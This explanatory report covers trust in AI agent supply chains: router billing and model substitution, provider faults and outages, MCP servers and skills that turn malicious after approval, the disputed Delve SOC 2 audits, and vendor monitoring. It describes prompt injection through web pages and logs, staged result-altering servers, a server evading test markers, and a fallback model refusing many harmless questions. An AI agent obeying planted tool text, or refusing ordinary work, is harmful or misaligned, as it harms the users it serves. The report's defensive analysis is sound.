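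Billing was a more common problem. For identical requests, five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. On one question for Astra, the official API counted 36 input tokens. A cheap router that Wu and colleagues call R11 counted 4,418, of which 4,224 were cached, meaning that the provider had stored them from earlier requests and charged less for them. R11's listed price was $1.50 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.15 per million cached ones, so the input cost

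- 36 × $1.50 / 1,000,000 = $0.000054 at the official count
- (194 × $1.50 + 4,224 × $0.15) / 1,000,000 = $0.000925 at R11's count

The customer paid about 17 times as much for the input. A million such questions would cost $925 instead of $54. The surplus would add only about 1% to the input cost of a long request with 50,000 uncached tokens.

Checking the bill against the price list would not have revealed this, because R11 deducted exactly the list price of the tokens it reported, which was $1.20 for the second round. The researchers could read account balances automatically at six routers, and at all six the charges matched the reported usage. Only R11 among those six had a large surplus, so it isn't known whether the four other routers with large surpluses also charged for theirs.

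The surplus may not be fraud. If R11 added the same hidden instructions to every request, a customer would see a fixed block of mostly cached tokens, although a false count would look identical. For an agent, hidden instructions could be worse than a false count, because the agent would act on directions its owner had never seen.

### Faults at the official provider

Customers who buy directly from a model's developer avoid the router, but they may still not get what they expect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that lowered the quality of Claude's replies in August and September of that year.

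The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

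On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some servers, and a few replies to English questions then contained Thai or Chinese characters or obvious errors in code. At about the same time, new code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

Users began to complain in early August, but their reports looked like ordinary complaints and contradicted one another. The misrouting was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, follow-ups usually went there too. One developer could have repeated problems while a colleague saw nothing unusual. About 30% of Claude Code users who sent requests during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

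A customer would have struggled to prove the fault. At a rate of 0.8%, 200 independent test requests would include only one or two affected requests on average, and TokenRhythm's experiments tested no substitution rate below 5%. Most outside tests of a closed model also use the official API as their standard, which was the faulty service in this case. Comparing it with the same models on Amazon's or Google's cloud might have helped. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and neither had the other two faults.

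Anthropic also had trouble finding the causes. Its routine evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. According to its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had found the causes, more than five weeks after the first fault began.

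Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The technical detail in its postmortem makes the explanation believable, but a customer who sees worse answers can't tell from outside whether a provider has made a mistake or is saving money.

### Silent updates and retirements

A provider can also change which model a name refers to. Claude Sonnet 5.5 became the default Sonnet model on Anthropic's API on 28 September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Outage*. The launch was public, but an agent set to use the default version could have started behaving differently without any change to its code. Requesting a dated version, where the provider offers one, avoids this much as pinning a package version does.

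However, a dated name doesn't guarantee that the software around the model stays the same. After the faults of 2025, Anthropic corrected its method of choosing tokens without renaming the models, and mentioned in a footnote that the output might differ slightly, so a few users might want to adjust their settings.

Updates also interfere with the tests. A buyer needs a new set of edge questions for each version. If the official model changes between two measurements, an honest router that still serves the old version may look dishonest. For this reason, Wu and colleagues collected new answers from the official model in each round.

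Pinning a model version works only until the provider eventually retires it. Requests for a retired model normally fail, which alerts the developer. A router could hide the failure by sending those requests to a newer model, and the agent would then continue on a model that nobody had tested it with. By then, the buyer could no longer compare the router's answers with the official version's.

### When a shared provider fails

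Many requests to Anthropic's models began to fail at 09:50 UTC on 23 November 2026. IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) quotes the company's status updates, which list errors on Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other models. Anthropic announced within eight minutes that it had identified the cause, and ten minutes later that it had deployed a fix. The monitoring site recorded problems for 78 minutes, until 11:08.

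A person using a chatbot can try again later, but an agent may stop in the middle of a job. It may have changed three of five files, or sent an email without yet recording that it did. If its software restarts the job from the beginning, the recipient may get the same email twice. Because many agents use the same few model companies, these interruptions affect unrelated businesses at the same time.

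Routers and agent programs can switch to a fallback model when the usual one fails. On that morning, switching from Opus 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5 might not have helped, since both were returning errors. A fallback from another company would have been safer, but two model companies can depend on the same service. When Microsoft's email system failed on 12 November 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported trouble with their connections to Microsoft 365, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026). An agent that needed a user's Outlook mail could have failed with either company's model.

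Developers adjust an agent's instructions and tool descriptions to the model they usually use, and a fallback model may also choose different tools, refuse ordinary work or obey hostile text that the usual model would ignore. Refusals can vary widely even under one model's name. In Wu and colleagues' retest, one router's "Opus 5" refused 29 of 135 harmless questions, while the official version refused one. Switching models without telling the user is model substitution, even if it is done only to keep the service running.

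Developers can reduce the risk by testing the fallback on the same tasks as the main model before they need it, and again after updates to either. They can also withhold permission for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending email or deleting files, while the fallback is in use. This delays some work, but if the programmer's assistant only has to sort her mail overnight, it can probably wait 78 minutes for the usual model to return.

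## Tool servers and skills that turn harmful after approval

The programmer approved her MCP server and her release-notes skill when she installed them. Their authors can change them afterwards without telling her, much as a router's operator can change the model behind a name. The companies and strangers whose code and data those authors use can also change them.

### What the user approves in an MCP call

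Suppose the programmer asks her assistant whether a package in her project has a known bug. The assistant uses the MCP server on her laptop to search the web:

1. The assistant's MCP client asks the server for a list of its tools. In the specification from Model Context Protocol (2025), each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which defines the arguments the tool accepts.
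2. The assistant adds the entries to the model's prompt. The model reads them and proposes a call, such as a search for the package's name.
3. The programmer approves or refuses the call.
4. The client sends the approved call to the server, which passes the query to the search company.
5. The server returns a result, the assistant adds it to the prompt, and the model decides what to do next.

The API company Zuplo writes in its MCP glossary that, under the specification, a person should always be able to refuse a tool call. But most of the open-source applications that Majeed and colleagues studied skip the approval step (step 3), so installing the server is often the only decision the user makes.

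Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, write a call as

C = ⟨d, x, y, τ⟩,

where d is the tool's name, description and schema, x is the arguments, y is the result, and τ is everything the server did while it ran, such as opening files or contacting other machines. The user approves d and sometimes x, and the model reads y. Neither normally sees τ, because the protocol doesn't transmit it.

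After approval, four things can change:

- The description. The client fetches the list again later, and the server can return different text.
- The code. An update can alter a server on the user's machine. The operator of a remote server can alter it at any time, without the user installing anything.
- The result. The approved code may contain a condition, such as a count of calls, that makes it start returning false results.
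- The services behind the server. The search company may return different data, or someone may break into it.

### The email server that copied its users' mail

The company Postmark sends email on behalf of other companies' software. In September 2025 somebody copied the code of its MCP server from GitHub and published it on npm as "postmark-mcp". Postmark had not published its own server there, so a developer who searched npm for the name would have found the copy.

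The security company Koi, which discovered the theft, reports that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line to the function that sends email, which blind-copied every message to an address controlled by the package's author. OSV's vulnerability record *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) lists the same version.

Approving each email would not have helped, because the model's call contained the recipient, subject and text, and the server added the extra recipient only after receiving the call. The result also looked normal. In the code reproduced in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*, the tool reports success and returns the message's number, intended recipient and subject, but not the blind copy. In Zhou and colleagues' notation, d, x and y looked the same as before, and only τ had changed.

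The server also didn't have to contact the attacker's machine, because it gave the extra address to Postmark, whose systems delivered the copy. Snyk advised users to block the attacker's domain on their networks, but this probably wouldn't have stopped the copies, because they weren't sent from the users' machines. The copies should have appeared in the users' email logs, which Postmark and Koi both advised users to check.

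The package's fifteen clean versions appeared within about two days. Snyk dates the first version to 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. This doesn't fit Koi's account of the case, which describes trust built up slowly and warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns harmful. Fifteen releases may look like a long record to someone who sees only the version number. A one-month cooldown would have kept the package out, since it had disappeared from npm by 25 September.

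The number of victims is uncertain. Koi guessed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and so estimated that about 300 organisations were affected. It also guessed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total, and one organisation may have accounted for several of them.

The author deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but existing installations could keep copying mail until users removed them. In their collection of public skills from June 2026, Jia and colleagues found a skill that still named postmark-mcp, and other skills that depended on that skill.

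### Servers that wait before they cheat

The author of postmark-mcp had to publish a new version to start the theft. A server can also contain the change from the beginning and activate it later. *TrustShiftProbe*, a benchmark from August 2026, defines such a staged attack as follows. Let r_t be the correct result of call t, and let A be the attacker's alteration. The server returns

- r_t, if t < N
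- A(r_t), if t ≥ N.

The server turns harmful at call N, so a reviewer who stops testing before call N sees only correct results. The tool's description stays the same throughout.

The benchmark covers nine kinds of alteration in four areas: financial data, navigation, web browsing and code repositories. It has ten tasks for each combination, or 360 in total. GPT-4o generated the tasks and the true and false values used for scoring. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer adopted the false value. Sessions in which the agent never received an altered result did not count.

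Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 69.5% of sessions across six models. The success rate was lowest against GPT-5, at 60.2%, and highest against GPT-4.1, at 74.1%. A defence called SHIELD reduced the average to 42.7%. The table shows results for five of the nine alterations, averaged over the models.

| What the server does after call N | Success without SHIELD | Success with SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
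| Returns empty results or stops responding | about 99% | about 99% |
| Returns real data about the wrong company, place or project | 90.6% | 74.0% |
| Reverses the meaning of a result, such as "pass" to "fail" | 87.9% | 38.3% |
| Shifts values a little further with each call | 77.1% | 40.5% |
| Tries to obtain secrets unrelated to the task | about 9% | about 7% |

The models usually refused to hand over secrets but accepted false data. This is plausible, since developers train models to resist suspicious instructions, but a false share price in the right format contains nothing suspicious.

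The first row inflates the average, because no model can answer correctly when the server withholds the data. A simple average of the other eight alterations is about 66% without SHIELD and 36% with it.

*TrustShiftProbe* also attributes the high success rate to the honest calls at the start, which it says make the agent less sceptical. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the paper reports no comparison with servers that cheated from the first call on the same tasks. The honest period helps an attacker pass a review beforehand, but the models might have believed the false data just as readily on the first call.

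SHIELD treats the early results, from the tool's honest period, as a record of normal behaviour. Its first check looks for missing fields and for empty results where earlier ones had content. The second compares field names with earlier ones, and numbers and record counts with their earlier ranges. The third uses a language model to judge whether the new result is plausible, though the headline figures are based on the first two checks. If a check raises a serious enough alarm, SHIELD blocks the result.

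This defence works less well for an agent that handles code. SHIELD reduced the attack success rate from 73.8% to 28.9% in financial tasks, but only from 70.0% to 64.7% in repository tasks. Repository results contain many fields that vary naturally, which makes an altered one harder to notice. A server that is malicious from the start can also corrupt the record of normal behaviour, and one that changes its results slowly enough can avoid crossing a threshold.

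SHIELD also raises false alarms, wrongly flagging 7.7% of benign calls. If these errors were independent, a session of 15 benign calls would have a 70% chance of at least one false alarm. The real figure may be lower because errors probably cluster on particular tools. Even so, the programmer could easily tire of the interruptions and switch SHIELD off.

All the tasks involved looking things up, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a false result would lead an agent to merge bad code or make a payment.

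### Honest servers with dangerous faults

A server can also become harmful even if its author is honest. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, looked for faults that could cause this in 15,452 public MCP server projects. Their program traces data through a server's code to check whether the arguments of a tool call reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command, and whether outside content reaches the model.

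The program produced 549 groups of possible faults. The researchers manually confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers, and 111 of those paths could let an attacker run code. The 87 servers are about 0.6% of the projects. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers applied strict criteria and left out other kinds of fault, such as missing login checks. In an earlier test, the program had found 30 of 32 known MCP vulnerabilities, while the best of four existing tools found 11.

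In one case, a server for viewing and editing text files listed a folder's contents by inserting the folder's path into a command. It checked only that the path was absolute, so a specially written path could run other commands. The model supplies the path, and an attacker might cause the model to supply a harmful one by planting instructions on a web page.

Another server retrieves reports from Solodit, a public collection of software vulnerabilities. It passed the data it received to `eval`, a JavaScript function that runs text as program code. Anyone who gained control of Solodit's replies could have run code on users' machines. Hou and colleagues don't report that anyone did. Even users who had read the tool's description and trusted its author depended on the security of Solodit's website.

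Text that a tool server returns can be harmful even if the server never runs it. Hou and colleagues cite a server for managing programs on Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. Text from those programs' logs could influence the agent's next tool call, so anyone who can write to a log could try to direct the agent.

Careful developers can repair the first two faults, but they can't fully repair the third. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (Krakauer and Schaad, 2026) describes a team that built a file-transfer server for large companies. The team tried to label returned content so that the agent could distinguish it from instructions, but failed because MCP had no way to carry or recognise such labels.

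### Whether hashing the descriptions helps

An assistant can guard against this by recording a hash of each tool description when the user approves it. It computes the hash again whenever it fetches the tool list, and asks for new approval if the two differ. According to Krakauer and Schaad, MCP has no integrity check for tool definitions.

This check is easy to run and catches some attacks. Suppose a new version of the programmer's search tool has an extra instruction in its description to include her project files in every query. The hash would change, and the assistant could show her the old and new text side by side before the model read the new one. The hash should also cover the schema, so that an extra argument triggers the same review.

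A July 2026 revision of MCP makes the comparison more practical. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions, and tool lists may no longer vary between connections. A server that follows this rule should therefore cause fewer unexplained changes, although a malicious server can ignore it.

The assistant also has to fetch the tool list at the right time. Under the 2025 specification, a server could announce that its tools had changed, and the client was supposed to request the new list. A bug report on the Cursor code editor's forum, *MCP*, describes Cursor and Claude Code ignoring these announcements during a session. Ignoring them delays the comparison, but the model also doesn't see the altered description while the client keeps the old list.

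Comparing hashes of a tool's description and schema doesn't detect a change that affects only the tool's behaviour. Snyk compared versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 of postmark-mcp and found only one notable difference, in the code that sends the message. The email tool's description and schema were the same, so their hash would have matched even though the server was copying mail.

Hashing the server's code as well, or pinning the package, would have revealed that update. The table compares the two methods for a server on the user's own machine.

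| What changes | Example | Hash of the description | Hash of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | New instructions in a search tool's description | Detects it | Detects it if the text is part of the code |
| Code | postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | Misses it | Detects it |
| Results after a set number of calls | *TrustShiftProbe* | Misses it | Misses it if the condition was in the approved code |
| Data from a service behind the server | The Solodit server | Misses it | Misses it |

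Users can't hash code that runs on a remote server. Even when the code runs locally, a hash has to cover everything that determines what runs. *TrustShiftProbe* cites MCPoison, a 2025 flaw in which the Cursor editor continued to trust an approved server configuration after someone had changed the command in it.

As with a pinned package, a matching hash doesn't show that the approved version was safe. Honest authors also often improve their descriptions, and users asked to approve every change may start doing so without reading. Description hashing is still worth using because it takes little effort, but it reliably covers only the first row of the table.

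### Watching what a server does

The alternative is to check behaviour, but many such defences have not been tested directly. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack. In only 278 of them had the source directly tested the safeguard against that attack. The review also found that attackers often plant something and activate it later, so a one-time check can easily miss it.

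MCPShield, which Zhou and colleagues published in February 2026, checks a server at three stages. Before first use, a language model invents test arguments from the tool's description and calls the tool with them, without using real user data. A model then judges whether each result fits the description. If N is the number of test calls, the server's score is

S = (number of results judged harmful or inconsistent) / N.

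MCPShield rejects the server if S exceeds a set threshold. Otherwise, a model reviews all the test results together before the agent may use the server.

During use, the server runs inside a guard that allows access only to certain files and internet addresses and records what the server does. After a number of calls, MCPShield starts regularly comparing recent records with the earliest ones, and rejects the server if its behaviour has drifted too far.

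Zhou and colleagues tested six models against 76 malicious servers. On average, agents avoided harm in 10.05% of cases without MCPShield and 95.30% with it.

The later stages matter more for servers that change than the averages suggest. One of the six test collections consisted of rug pulls, in which a server changes its behaviour after approval. Testing before use caught between 2% and 55% of these, depending on the model. With Kimi-K2, the weakest model here, the tests caught 2%, the guard another 58%, and the comparison of past calls another 18%. In the other five collections, the comparison of past calls caught nothing further. It is therefore a specialised defence against slow changes, and it doesn't help an agent that uses a server only once or twice.

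Testing a server took roughly 10 to 100 times as many tokens as using it normally. Zhou and colleagues consider this acceptable because the agent can reuse the result. That reasoning holds when the programmer uses the same search server every day, but less so when an agent finds a new server for each task.

MCPShield also rejected some benign servers, at a rate that depended heavily on the model. Over five runs, the false rejection rate averaged 2.35% with GPT-4o-mini and 29.41% with Qwen3-235B. A rate near 30% would make the system hard to use. The percentages for most models are consistent with a sample of only 17 benign servers, so the differences between the better models may be due to chance.

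The guard has two further weaknesses. Each test call carries a marker that identifies it as a test, so a malicious server that could read the marker could behave well until calls arrived without it. The guard also works only where the user can observe the server running, and a remote operator can keep τ hidden. Zhou and colleagues therefore limited their study to servers that users host themselves.

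MCPShield might well have missed postmark-mcp. The server would have returned ordinary success messages during the tests, and it contacted only Postmark, which the guard would have had to permit. To find the extra recipient, the guard would have needed to inspect the contents of each request. A separate program could more simply read Postmark's log and compare each email's recipients with those the agent requested. A single unexpected address would expose the malicious server, which could not alter the log without authority to do so.

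### Malicious skills and their copies

Skills are harder to check than MCP servers because their instructions, scripts and dependencies have no standard structure. In early 2026, security companies found malicious skills on the marketplace of OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant that can run commands on its user's computer. Koi reported 341 of them, according to the titles of the reports that Jia and colleagues used. The title of a wider study by Snyk gives 1,467 malicious payloads and prompt injection in 36% of skills. The two totals count different things, so they can't be added or compared, and neither shows how many of the skills were harmless at first.

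Removing a skill from a marketplace does not remove the copies people have made of it. Jia and colleagues found two of the reported OpenClaw skills, clawhub1 and clawbhub, in another public GitHub repository. Other skills that used the same collection could still load them. The researchers reported the copies to the developers.

Users of Claude Code have complained that skills are often copied into a collection without a record of their original location or version. People who have the copy don't receive later harmful changes to the original, but they also miss corrections and warnings, and can't easily find out that they need them.

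A skill's name is little help in tracing the original. About 59% of the skills that Jia and colleagues collected share a name with at least one other, and nearly all skills with a shared name differ in content. If the programmer's release-notes skill refers to the project-history skill only by name, she may get a different skill from the one the release-notes skill's author tested.

### What skills inherit

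Jia and colleagues found that 22.3% of skills depend directly on outside services, 15.5% on packages and 8.9% on other skills, with some overlap. Dependencies on other skills hide the most from a reader, because the reused skills can bring in packages of their own. Of all skills with dependencies, 22.4% get packages only this way. For example, 1,495 skills directly require rimraf, a package for deleting files, and another 5,160 inherit it without naming it.

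Some skills can't sensibly be reviewed one at a time because they refer back to one another. About 30% of skills with dependencies have a loop like this in their dependency chain. One collection about Bitcoin custody contains 140 skills that refer back to one another. Someone who installs one may need to review them all, and a change to any of them can affect the rest.

Jia and colleagues searched these chains for known problems and for text patterns that may indicate a risk.

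| What the chain contains | Skills affected | Affected only through a dependency |
|---|---|---|
| A publicly reported malicious skill | 194 | 26 |
| A reported malicious or vulnerable MCP server | 29 | 27 |
| A command pattern that fetches and runs remote code | 6,097 | 3,888 |
| A pattern typical of credential theft | 1,189 | 812 |
| A pattern typical of prompt injection | 1,413 | 913 |
| Access to code repositories or issue trackers | 3,566 | 2,600 |

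The first two rows are based on published reports, and their numbers are small. About one in 7,400 skills (194 in total) is linked to a reported malicious skill. The study's figure of 13.4% for inherited malicious skills is a share of these 194 skills (26 of them), not of all skills.

The next three rows count matching text, not confirmed attacks. A legitimate installation guide may also include instructions for the agent to fetch and run a script. The last row describes an ability that many skills need but users may not expect. One skill in the study gained access to GitHub by using a second skill, although its own text never mentioned the GitHub server.

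Jia and colleagues recommend that each skill come with a record of the exact version and source of everything it uses, much like a package lock file. They also want installers to offer a command that checks the whole chain of dependencies and warns about known problems. The record would let the programmer see that the project-history skill had changed before she let her assistant load the new version. The command would find clawhub1 in a copied collection, but it would have missed postmark-mcp until Koi published its report.

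## Delve's disputed audits and the continuous checking of vendors

A company can pin or hash the code on its own machines, but it can't inspect how a broker stores tokens on its servers. Before buying an online service, a company usually asks for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion of the vendor's security.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The vendor describes its system and lists its controls, which are measures such as closing a former employee's accounts within a day or having a second engineer approve every code change. A licensed accounting firm then examines them. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor can add other subjects, such as availability or privacy.

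A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type II report covers a period, typically six to twelve months according to Compliance Hub, and the auditor also tests whether the controls worked during it. If a vendor claims that a second engineer approves every code change, a Type I auditor looks at the rule and the settings that enforce it. A Type II auditor also checks a sample of the changes made in the period for approvals.

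Many vendors show their reports only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, but the forum software company Discourse has put one online. Its *CDCK 2026 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2026) covers 1 June 2025 to 31 May 2026 and has about 30 pages of tests. A customer who reads it in December 2026 relies on evidence six to eighteen months old.

The report may not cover the vendor's own suppliers. A vendor can "carve out" a supplier such as its cloud host, which means the auditor checks how the vendor oversees the host but doesn't test the host's controls. To learn about those controls, a customer has to get the host's report, which may carve out suppliers of its own.

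The vendor chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor may lose work to a lenient one. The vendor's customers rely on the audit but normally have no contract with the auditor. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, requires firms in its peer review programme to be reviewed every three years, so a firm that became careless just after one review could issue reports for almost three years before the next. Oliver argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that oversight hasn't kept up with the demand for fast, cheap reports.

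Buyers contribute to that demand. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, describes purchasing departments that insist on a report and stop asking questions once they have it. Chio runs a vendor-risk software company, so he has an interest in persuading them to ask more. McKenzie, in *Delve into compliance theatre*, calls compliance "viral". A company that has promised its customers to use only secure suppliers has to demand reports from those suppliers, who then demand reports from their own.

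Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests that a buyer check whether a report covers the service they will use, when the auditor did the tests, what has changed since, and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest. For example, a broker's report might cover its main product but not a new system for running agents' tool calls. These questions are worth asking and take perhaps an hour to answer, but they all assume that the audit took place.

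### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for audits. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and investors later valued it at $300 million. In December 2025 a spreadsheet with links to hundreds of its clients' audit reports leaked, and an email to the clients claimed that the reports were fraudulent.

In March 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous author who works for one of those clients, published *Delve* (2026) after investigating with people from several others. The article accuses the company of supplying clients with invented evidence that they only had to click to accept, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. It also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions and that audit firms signed them without doing their own checks. If this is true, the reports were worthless as evidence, because an auditor has to design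 the tests and reach a conclusion independently.

According to DeepDelver's account of buying the service, Delve first asked for $15,000 and came down to $6,000 when the client mentioned a competitor. For that price it offered a SOC 2 audit, a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the client's systems. Even if the rest had been free, the test would have cost $30 an hour, which should have made any buyer suspicious. The client signed anyway. It had no time to rewrite security policies that it knew were inaccurate, so it adopted them as they were. It also won business with a public "trust page" that listed measures it had never taken.

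The leaked documents are the strongest evidence. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports shared nearly identical passages, including the same grammatical mistakes. All 259 Type II reports had the same auditor's conclusion, with the same word missing. Somebody evidently copied the text, but that doesn't prove the tests were never done, because auditors' opinions follow standard wording anyway.

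Compliance Hub points out that none of those 259 organisations reported a security incident. How suspicious this is depends on how common such incidents are. If each organisation had a 1% chance of a reportable incident during its audit period, the chance of no incidents would be 0.99^259, or about 7%. With a 2% chance each, it would be about 0.5%.

Delve denies the accusations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the reports, that clients may bring their own auditor, and that compliance work naturally produces standardised text. Delve later denied faking evidence and described its pre-written material as templates. The founders called the article "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

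The two sides therefore agree that Delve supplied ready-made text. They disagree about whether clients were meant to replace it with accurate information, and whether the auditors did any real work. Delve has since promised to label its templates more clearly and offered clients free repeat audits and penetration tests. It also dropped some audit firms from its network as substandard, and its chief executive admitted that it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's site that summarises reporting by TechCrunch. With these steps, Delve concedes that some of the auditing was poor, but not that it wrote the conclusions.

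The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Some clients have started over with other providers, including the dictation company Wispr Flow, which names a new software supplier and a new auditor in *Our path to a new, independent audit*. Chio noted in May 2026 that the allegations remained unproven, but a buyer doesn't have to wait for a verdict, because a vendor with a Delve report can get a new audit whether or not the old one was sound.

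LiteLLM was also a client of Delve and has since left. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* repeats an allegation that fake credentials from Delve led to LiteLLM's compromise. The known course of the attack doesn't support this. The attackers got LiteLLM's publishing credentials through an infected security scanner. There is no good reason to think an honest auditor would have prevented this, and most auditors would probably have counted the scanner in LiteLLM's favour.

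### Checking a vendor after the purchase

Vendor validation means checking that a supplier's security and behaviour match its claims. A SOC 2 report is one piece of evidence, but it starts to go out of date as soon as the audit period ends. Continuous validation repeats the checks for as long as the company uses the vendor. For example, take a 40-person company where everyone uses the same assistant as the freelance programmer.

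Continuous checking starts with an inventory. A Google Workspace administrator can list the outside applications that employees have connected and the permissions each one holds. At Vercel, such a list should have shown AI Office Suite. The list sometimes reveals a company behind the chosen product, as with Hyperagent, whose users had to look for "Composio". But it doesn't include the suppliers of the company that registered the application.

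For software, the inventory should include a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. A good one also lists the packages that other packages brought in. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can also describe AI systems, including their models and training data. An agent's inventory also needs its MCP servers, skills and routers. It will still miss anything the agent finds and installs during a task, unless the agent's software records that too. Build tools such as LiteLLM's scanner are usually missing, and so are the suppliers behind a remote service. European privacy law helps a little with those suppliers, because a vendor that processes personal data for customers needs their authorisation to pass it to another processor. Many vendors therefore publish a list of these subcontractors.

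The company then ranks the services by access. A free package that runs next to the company's cloud keys belongs above an expensive design tool that holds only draft logos. The company should rank subcontractors the same way, by what they hold. If the broker stores its tokens with a cloud host, a failure at the host could be as bad as one at the broker. A subcontractor that the inventory missed gets no rank, so it is worth asking the highest-ranked vendors directly who else can read the company's data.

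The company gives each piece of evidence an expiry date. It might accept a Type II report until a year after the audit period ends, and an employee's OAuth grant for 90 days, after which the employee has to confirm that they still need it. Between audits, vendors often provide a letter in which their managers state that nothing important has changed. No auditor has tested that statement, so it should expire much sooner. To check beyond the first link, the company can read which suppliers the report carves out and ask for their reports, though few buyers will get past the second link this way. Repairs also need deadlines. LiteLLM's staff marked a leaked key for cancellation in May, and it still worked in October.

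Behavioural tests can cover the whole chain at once. The company can send a router the same edge questions each week, or compare its email provider's log with the messages its agents asked to send. If three resellers are between the agent and the model, the test shows a wrong answer whichever of them caused it, but not which one did. The company can also plant decoy credentials and watch for anyone using them. As with the router tests, a clean result doesn't prove that nothing is wrong, and a thief who copies data without using it doesn't change the service's behaviour.

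Simple tests can be the most useful. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* describes a fault at Irregular, a company that tests Anthropic's models. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. The earliest resulting incident dates from April, and neither company knew of the fault until extra monitoring revealed it. A daily script that tried to open an outside website from those machines would probably have found the fault at once.

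Events such as a new subcontractor or owner, a request for wider permissions, a change of auditor or news of a breach should prompt a new review before the next one is due. The contract can require the vendor to report changes among its direct subcontractors. To learn of events further down the chain, the company mostly depends on the news or on luck, as when OpenAI gave one Vercel customer an early warning.

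Finally, the company rehearses cutting a vendor off. It connects a test account through the broker, cancels the token at Google or GitHub, and confirms that the old token no longer works. It also records how long this took and what stopped working. Composio's customers could have learned from a rehearsal before May 2026 that deleting a connection did not cancel the token. The company learns little about distant subcontractors this way, but it can limit the damage they do, because a cancelled token is useless to anyone who has copied it.

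### How often to check

Suppose a fault starts at a random time and any check made while it lasts will find it. If checks are a time T apart and the fault lasts for a shorter time d, the chance of catching it is d/T. A fault that lasts longer than T is certain to be caught, on average after T/2, which is six months for a yearly review. The table applies this to the March attack on LiteLLM, with two estimates of its length, and to the Composio breach, treating each as if an outsider could have seen it. The last row is for any fault that lasts longer than T.

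| Fault | Yearly check | Daily check | Hourly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes (LiteLLM's figure for its bad packages in March) | 0.008% | 2.8% | 67% |
| 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI's figure for the same packages) | 0.03% | 10.6% | 100% |
| 8 hours 10 minutes (suspicious activity at Composio) | 0.09% | 34% | 100% |
| Lasting | Found after 6 months on average | Found after 12 hours on average | Found after 30 minutes on average |

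Hourly checks would avoid only a third of the exposure from 40-minute faults, even if the company reacted instantly. They would catch two-thirds of the faults, on average 20 minutes after each one starts. With the longer duration from PyPI, they would avoid about 80% of the exposure. Both results assume that somebody already knows what to look for, and on 24 March no one did until an infected computer ran out of memory.

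Real checks also miss things. If each one has a probability q of noticing a lasting fault, the average delay becomes

T(1/q − 1/2).

A yearly review with a 50% chance of detecting a fault takes 18 months on average to find it. A weekly check with only a 10% chance takes about nine and a half weeks. A crude automatic test that runs often can therefore find faults sooner than a careful annual review, provided that missing a fault once doesn't make the test more likely to miss it again. Running the test more often doesn't help with faults it can't detect at all.

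Monitoring suits faults that persist, such as an overly broad OAuth grant, an uncancelled key, a machine with an internet connection it shouldn't have, or a router that regularly substitutes a cheaper model. A poisoned release, a token theft or a single altered tool call can do its damage before the next check. The company therefore has to prevent such attacks or limit their effect in advance, with pinned packages, cooldowns, narrow permissions and separate build environments.

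Many incidents need both, because a short attack can leave a lasting problem. The passwords that the March packages stole keep working until their owners change them. A daily search for affected versions would have been too late to stop the theft on most machines, but a company could still have used it to identify the passwords it needed to change, months before the stolen archive surfaced in August.

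### Security ratings of companies

A customer can't run hourly tests inside a vendor's network, but Bitsight, SecurityScorecard and similar companies sell ratings as a substitute, based on what anyone can observe from the internet. They look for outdated software on public servers, badly configured email and web encryption, infected computers that contact known criminal servers, and leaked passwords. They update the ratings continually and don't need the vendor's cooperation.

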